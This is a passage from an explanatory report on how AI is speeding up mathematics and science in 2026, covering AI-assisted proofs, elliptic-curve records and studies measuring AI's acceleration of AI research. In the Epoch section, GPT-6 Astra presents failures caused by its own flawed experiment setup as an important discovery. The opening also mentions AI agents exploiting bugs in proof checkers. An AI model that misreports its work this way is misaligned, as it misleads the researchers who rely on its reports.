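The last question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding such bugs. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people. Breitner also built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

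### How current systems find proofs

In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. On its second attempt it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. They did not prove the hypothesis but found a new partial result on a related question. Anthropic says Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, while Claude and another employee translated it into Lean.

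Lean also helps during the search for a proof. A model can write a step, read the error message if Lean rejects it, and try again without waiting for a person to check it.

The amount of human guidance varies widely. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Torres gives the total as 377, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives 706. Torres cites a *Quanta* report that most of them came from a single prompt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, took months of repeated work by an expert and Claude.

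### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers to the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

extended to almost all complex numbers s. It equals zero at the negative even numbers, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to x, written π(x), stays close to a simple estimate li(x), the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x. For every x above 2,657,

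|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

There are about 279 trillion primes below 10^16, and this bound guarantees that the estimate is within about 150 million of the true number, an error of less than one part in a million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's statement. Its timeline starts on 6 October, with a result announced by OpenAI, and ends just under six weeks later, on 16 November.

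Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of an equation in certain finite number systems. In simple cases, the method constructs a polynomial with a zero repeated m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Claude suggested imitating the repeats with a very long chain of "theta lifts", an existing operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge chose the setting, but writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

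The proof exists only as 17 million lines of Lean. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and the statement it proves was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Alpöge said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but later admitted this was a joke. Landymore (2026) puts the real figure at 60,000 in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

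### Exotic spheres and quantum speed-ups

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is the claim that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into a four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to the ordinary sphere without creating corners or creases. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), mathematicians had settled the related questions in every other dimension by 2003. That is true of the original, continuous version, but counterexamples to the smooth version, called exotic spheres, have been known in some higher dimensions since the 1950s.

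According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026, totaling about 465 pages. The papers construct "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but never smoothly. They give two ways to tell the spaces apart. One uses Khovanov homology, a technique first developed to distinguish knots, and the other counts solutions to equations that originated in physics. The accompanying Lean proof uses the second method. It establishes one counterexample, while the papers construct infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains. Neither OpenAI's papers nor the reports on them give the time the work took, so it can't be compared with the six weeks for Riemann.

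The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture took much less time to prove. It concerns how many bits of an input a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question about it. Quantum computers can sometimes read exponentially fewer bits than ordinary ones, but the known examples depend on inputs with a special structure. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no such exponential advantage on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Lean has checked the proof, and Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes that human experts have gone through and understood it.

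### The elliptic-curve record and the problems still open

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with a minor restriction on a and b. Number theorists look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. Drawing lines through known solutions produces more of them. The curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to reach all the others this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank has a maximum.

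The Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record did not rise to 29 until 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that their prompt was fairly simple, though both had extensive knowledge of the field. By 17 October, when theHigherGeometer (2026) posted the news, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and the amateur number theorist Samuel Li had reached 32. Their result is easy to check because *Rank ≥ 32*, on Andrej Dujella's website, lists 32 independent solutions.

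All of these curves came from a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in a way that yields promising curves. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Li and others have since searched about 10^19 curves and found three of rank at least 32. Li has also found several other surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's, so the method has improved a little. But Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, saw no sign that anyone had a way to reach arbitrarily high ranks. His collaborator Blair Butler thinks settling whether ranks have a limit would take "some kind of genuine new idea".

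Four of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward, were still wholly or partly unsolved in late November. One of the four is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

### Old questions, mostly old methods

People posed all of these questions and developed most of the methods that answered them. The table also includes a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", that is, stop being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI announced a solution in September, and in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI heavily, proved that blow-up can happen even without an outside force.

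| Result | Where the method came from | How well people understand the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves of rank 30–32 | Elkies's technique of 2006 | Fully |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without a force | One of the routes experts expected to work | The strategy is clear, but the paper needs rewriting |
| Exotic spheres | Two existing research programmes | Experts have only begun to study it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Stepanov's method and decades of number theory | A few key ideas |

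A proof is a finite text, so people could in principle have found any of these proofs with enough effort. By the strict definition, AI is a work-speeding tool here. But nobody would have attempted some of this work by hand. At 100 lines a day, one person would need about 465 years to write 17 million lines of Lean, although Alpöge suspects most of those lines are unnecessary.

Faster work can still open new areas of research, and the exotic spheres are the most likely example. Until December nobody knew whether they existed, and now topologists have infinitely many to classify. Follow-up work began within a day. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Kim Morrison, who helped develop the mathematical tools behind the first of OpenAI's two routes, describes starting a project to formalize that route in Lean as well, and invites mathematicians and their AIs to contribute.

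Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true would be less valuable than the new mathematics that experts expected a proof to require. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and had worked out its consequences in hundreds of papers and books. Those consequences no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, on a first look, the proof appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a web of connections between distant parts of mathematics. Claude's chain of theta lifts may be a new idea of lasting value, but so far the evidence is mainly Alpöge's own account. Williams thinks the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to judge this yet.

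### Is solving problems the right goal?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object to companies using them as a benchmark. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) reports their argument that a famous problem is valuable because solving it has usually required a new insight, which other mathematicians then simplify until students can learn it. Solutions are therefore a proxy for understanding, and a company that pursues them directly may get the answers without the insight. The medallists add that rushed announcements fail to credit earlier work, and that students need problems to develop their own abilities.

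Tao had given an example eight days earlier, in a post on 3 September (Tao, 2026). He argued that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would do little for weather forecasting, because engineers already know how well their simulations work. He saw the problem's value as a source of new mathematics, and thought a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. OpenAI announced its solution five days after the post. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. A mathematician who studies the written proof is therefore not studying the argument that the computer checked.

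In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists and argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages and is too large for any one person to absorb fully. Many people may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they do with the largest human ones. The classification is a fair precedent for a single long proof, but it took decades, whereas OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

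In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, accepts that proofs were a proxy. He proposes "motivated explanations" as a better one and wants universities to give people credit for them much as they have for new proofs. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) finds that mathematicians have generally reacted positively, even though they expect their daily work to change.

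Whether or not the medallists are right about the harm, their objection matters for measuring acceleration, because the number of solved problems, like the number of papers, can rise faster than knowledge does. AI may also help people understand proofs, but there is better evidence so far that it helps them find errors. When a 940-page human-written draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

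### Six months is too short to identify the shape

OpenAI first solved a fairly well-known problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026, little more than six months before the exotic spheres result. Mathematicians and AI together are clearly solving famous problems more often than before, but it is too early to tell whether the increase will last.

One reason to expect a burst is that open problems had accumulated for more than a century. Suppose a field has 1,000 well-known open problems and mathematicians add 20 a year. If AI solves 250 a year, the backlog will run out in a little over four years. The number solved each year would then fall to 20, even if AI kept improving. The rate could stay high if solutions raise enough good new questions, as the exotic spheres might.

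The elliptic-curve record has followed a similar pattern on a small scale. It took 18 years to rise by one, then rose by three in about two months, and then did not change for at least a month. That pause is far too short to show that the method has reached its limit.

There is even less evidence on whether growth itself has sped up. AI went from the Erdős problem to the Riemann hypothesis in six months, faster than most people expected. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and in July forecasts on Metaculus still pointed to the 2040s. But companies choose which results to announce, and nobody can work out how quickly the success rate is rising without a list of the problems their models tried and failed to solve.

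## Does AI open new domains of discovery or speed up existing work?

By the strict definition, AI has so far mostly sped up existing work in structural biology and mathematics. But some people think this definition misses what is new about AI. Some scientists describe it as an instrument like the telescope, which shows people what they could not see before. Some economists call it a general method of invention, useful in almost every field. Critics argue that it mainly helps researchers do more of the same work on a narrower range of subjects. Another objection is that AI is not comparable to an instrument like the telescope because it only draws inferences from observations and does not supply them.

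### A telescope for data

In the *Dædalus* essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) calls AI the latest in a line of instruments that includes the telescope, the microscope and the computer, and says it finds patterns in data too large for anyone to take in. Kohli is a vice president at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold and most of the essay's other main examples.

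One of these is GNoME, a system that predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable materials. It learned from about 48,000 known stable materials, 20,000 from experiments and 28,000 from conventional computation. It then proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable enough to be potentially useful. Kohli equates this with 800 years of progress.

Measuring GNoME's gain in years of earlier progress implies that it speeds up existing work. The laws of quantum chemistry are well known, and GNoME's achievement was to approximate them with little computation, so that it could quickly scan materials that conventional methods would have needed centuries to evaluate. The 380,000 materials are also predictions, and a laboratory that made and tested one a day would need over a thousand years to check them all.

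Brain research better supports the comparison with instruments. In 2024 a team led by Jeff Lichtman at Harvard and Viren Jain at Google used AI to reconstruct a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice from more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of electron microscope images. They found over 150 million synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and some previously unknown structures. A person marking one synapse a minute without a break would need about 285 years. The observations came from the microscope, but nobody would have traced the circuit by hand. AI extended an existing instrument, much as computers did for X-ray crystallography.

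Kohli also predicts that AI will have enabled dozens of Nobel-level breakthroughs within five years. Even if this came true, we couldn't confirm it by counting Nobel Prizes, because the number awarded each year is nearly fixed.

### A general method of invention

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern suggested that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, may be a new method of invention useful in many fields. That breadth would make it more like printing than the telescope. In *AI in Science* (2025), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl develop the idea, describing much of science as a search through huge numbers of possible combinations and AI as a way to decide where to look.

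Suppose a chemist wants a mixture of 4 ingredients from a shelf of 30. There are 27,405 possible mixtures, and about one in 1,000 works. A laboratory that tests 100 mixtures a year at random will find one that works about once every ten years. Suppose an AI model has learned from earlier results to pick mixtures of which one in 50 works. The same 100 tests then yield two working mixtures a year, 20 times as many as random testing.

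But the ingredients on the shelf can make only about 27 good mixtures, so at two a year the laboratory would run out in less than 14 years, and the AI's burst of discoveries would end. Adding one new ingredient to the shelf would create 4,060 further mixtures that no search of the old shelf could have found. In this example, the AI speeds up existing work, while whatever supplies the new ingredient opens a new domain.

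Agrawal, McHale and Oettl write the productivity of research as a product:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α measures how productive researchers are at finding questions, β at finding ideas that might answer them, γ at designing what to test, and δ at testing. The AI in the example multiplies γ by 20, and so multiplies ω by 20. But under Benjamin Jones's formula, if designing tests accounts for a quarter of research spending and machines become 20 times as productive at it, progress speeds up only about 1.5 times.

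The right formula depends on what the AI improves. In the example, AI raised the value of each test and the number of tests stayed the same, so the whole gain reached the final result. If the AI had instead suggested 20 times as many mixtures, no better than before, the laboratory would still have tested 100 a year and found one good mixture a decade. AI therefore helps most when it improves what goes into the slowest step, and very little when it only produces more candidates for that step.

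The model also assumes that the amount of new knowledge each year is ω × A × S, where A is the existing stock of knowledge and S is the number of scientists. A single lasting improvement in ω would then permanently raise the percentage growth rate of knowledge, which is the kind of acceleration that matters most for timelines. But this requires ω to stay at its new level, and Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has been falling for decades.

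Agrawal, McHale and Oettl are fairly cautious about the size of AI's effect, and would call it transformational if economic growth rose from 2% to 4% a year. They expect AI to assist researchers more than replace them over the next ten years or so, because human judgement will remain hard to imitate. They also suggest that tools that summarise the literature could reduce the growing amount a researcher must learn before contributing anything new.

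### More papers on fewer topics

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, worry that AI will help researchers improve predictions within a mistaken theory. Astronomers before Copernicus made an Earth-centred system fit the sky by adding more circles to it, and AI would be very good at making such adjustments. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do, and may overlook questions that AI tools handle badly.

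Two large studies of published research partly support these concerns. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI research covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

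The figures for individual scientists probably overstate AI's effect, because scientists chose whether to use it, and those in ambitious, well-funded laboratories were likely to publish more anyway. The narrowing of topics is small but harder to explain this way, since ambition does not obviously lead scientists to narrower topics. It may be partly because scientists first applied AI to subjects that already had large datasets, where it works best. Most of the papers predate ChatGPT and used older forms of machine learning.

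Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied the use of newer language models in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They analyzed about two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three archives, up to mid-2024. They used software to detect signs that a language model had helped write an abstract, then compared each author's output before and after the first such sign with that of similar authors whose abstracts showed none. Output rose by about a third in the archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half in the archives for biology and social science. The gains were largest for authors who were probably not native English speakers.

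Quality became harder to judge. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of later publication in a journal or at a conference among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. Researchers who adopted language models also cited a wider variety of earlier work, which counts against the idea that AI always narrows research, although researchers can cite varied papers without studying varied topics.

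This comparison is better than one between users and non-users, but researchers may start using a language model just when they have a lot to write up. It also counts manuscripts, which can increase in number without any increase in findings. The mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem in *The End of Mathematics*. In his story, which he says is not a prediction, AI becomes far better than people at mathematics and output increases enormously, but mathematical progress stalls.

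The evidence from AlphaFold is mixed. After its release, laboratories solved more variants of familiar proteins and relatively few new folds, but other biologists began studying proteins they had neglected.

### Observations and inferences

Galileo's telescope provided information that nobody had when it revealed the moons of Jupiter. No AI could have found them in the star catalogues of 1600, which contained no evidence of them. An AI system that works only with existing data cannot add new observations, which seems to limit what it can discover.

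The limit is less strict than it sounds, because inference from existing data can lead to discoveries. Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position using existing records of Uranus's motion. Instruments also rely on inference, since crystallographers have to calculate their maps of proteins from diffraction data.

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede instead asks why scientists are entitled to trust a result. They can trust an instrument because people understand how it works and have tested it. They can trust an expert for other reasons, including the expert's ability to justify a conclusion. Duede argues that neither kind of trust applies to deep learning, which has features of both instruments and experts.

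Discovery slows down when people don't trust a result until someone has checked it. Leeuwenhoek's observations of bacteria, for example, had to wait for Hooke to confirm them. How much this slows discovery with AI varies between fields. Lean checks proofs mechanically, so mathematicians don't need to trust the system that wrote them, and Duede's problem hardly arises. A predicted material or drug has to be tested by experiment, so the prediction saves time only if it spares researchers from testing many worse candidates.

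AI can also go beyond existing data. If it chooses the next experiment and a laboratory or computer carries it out, the combined system makes new observations. This is easiest in AI research, because most of the experiments are computer programs.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are now getting better at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they used to. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to help from AI, which would mean that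 this help alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, less than a year away. We can't tell from one measured doubling whether it will compound, because a permanently doubled rate and the start of much faster growth would look the same at this point.

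*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, separately from other research skills. Its eight tasks came from areas of AI research such as choosing training data and adapting existing models. The model under test described experiments in words, and a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard of comparison.

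The main score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40 scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, which means it would typically have needed about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

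When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final results, they found no such acceleration. The models' results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have become much faster at reaching a good solution, but their best solutions have kept improving at the old pace. The speed is still valuable to a company short of chips, because doubling efficiency has about the same effect as doing each experiment twice as fast.

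None of the 540 solutions that the researchers classified contained a major component that was new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined published methods. The human experts did not invent anything by this standard either, and 92% of their solutions tuned or combined what was already known. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to come up with a new idea, so the test can't show that people would do better. It does show that AI can exceed experts at recombining known methods, which seems to make up much of ordinary AI research.

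The tasks were deliberately easy to score, unlike most real research. When the researchers hid the scoring method in a variant of four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient. With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tried models on its own work, where good results are harder to define. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

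In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the experiment's setup first.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in under a month, while OpenAI's did not improve. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

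The finding that no task met the standard is less discouraging than it sounds, because Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks as soon as AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI can't do.

Epoch's results are compatible with TasteVal's because the tasks differ. In TasteVal, a model learns within minutes whether its solution has improved, while at Epoch it has to judge for itself whether an article makes the right point. The disagreement over timelines is largely about which kind of task AI research resembles more.

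### Will AI research follow mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. By 2030, he expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field. He made these predictions in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), an essay published a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

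Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or find new fields of mathematics. But he argues that AI solved famous problems without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, while an AI company can use a method that makes training cheaper or models better without knowing why it works. A system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas would therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

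The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, two years earlier from ideas that were already available. If many other combinations of existing ideas remain undiscovered, AI could find them quickly.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to checking ideas. A computer can check a proof without running any experiment, but researchers can often test a new training method properly only by training a model with it. The problem is worse for Patel's own example, the transformer, which Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) lists among the breakthroughs that help only at large scale. An AI researcher with many ideas and a small experiment budget might have tried the transformer at small scale, seen little benefit, and moved on.

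In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software within about three years at 10–20%. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took part in the same discussion, puts that chance at over 50%.

Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding large improvements with the same chips and roughly the same data, though he does not deny that AI helps AI researchers. The loop of AI improving AI would have to continue while efficiency rose by many factors of ten, and produce about ten years of progress in six months. That is a twentyfold speed-up, whereas METR measured about a twofold one. Erdil mainly argues that the evidence is too thin to expect the larger speed-up, which is reasonable, but he gives no particular reason for the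 loop to stop at any given point.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's calculations, whether AI progress can sustain itself depends heavily on the last tasks left to humans. They put their results into an economic model of AI research, and progress could sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI directed all the research. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, progress could sustain itself only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took up more than about 30% of spending. In another forecasting model, the three-month doubling moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. That calculation assumes AI improves as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, but TasteVal did not measure how well AI chooses problems.

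In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to train large models. That would make experiments far easier without making the resulting models very different in nature. Lambert thinks AI will remain a tool for speeding up existing work, even in AI research, and that good ideas will become scarcer relative to the means of testing them.

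### The modern equivalents of lenses and stains

The microscope needed better lenses, stains, pure cultures and a theory of disease before it changed medicine. AI also needs complements, mainly computing power, experiments and judgement.

Computing power is the closest counterpart to better lenses, because more of it reveals effects that small experiments miss. Like lenses, it has the drawback that somebody has to manufacture it, though for now supply does not seem to be holding back the leading companies. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

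Experiments can test AI's ideas, much as stains and pure cultures let biologists test what they thought they saw. But AI still seems weak at choosing experiments in biology. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, withheld what the laboratory had decided, and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it.

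This seems to contradict TasteVal, where the same Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the experts did. One reason may be that TasteVal scores what an experiment achieved, while LabBench scores agreement with what the laboratory did, which may not have been the best choice. Another may be that a model in TasteVal can try an idea, see the score and adjust, while an agent in LabBench has to commit at once. Biologists are usually closer to the LabBench agent's situation, since a wrong choice can set them back weeks.

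Judgement about what is worth studying resembles the missing theory of disease. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar weakness in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

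Kohli says that AI agents, because of their poor judgement, often find a solution that breaks an assumption the scientists had in mind but never wrote down, so people have to state problems much more exactly than they would for a colleague. This should matter less in AI research than in biology, because an AI company can often define success as a higher score at a lower cost. A biologist who asks for a promising drug target has no such score, and may need years of experiments to learn whether the answer was good.
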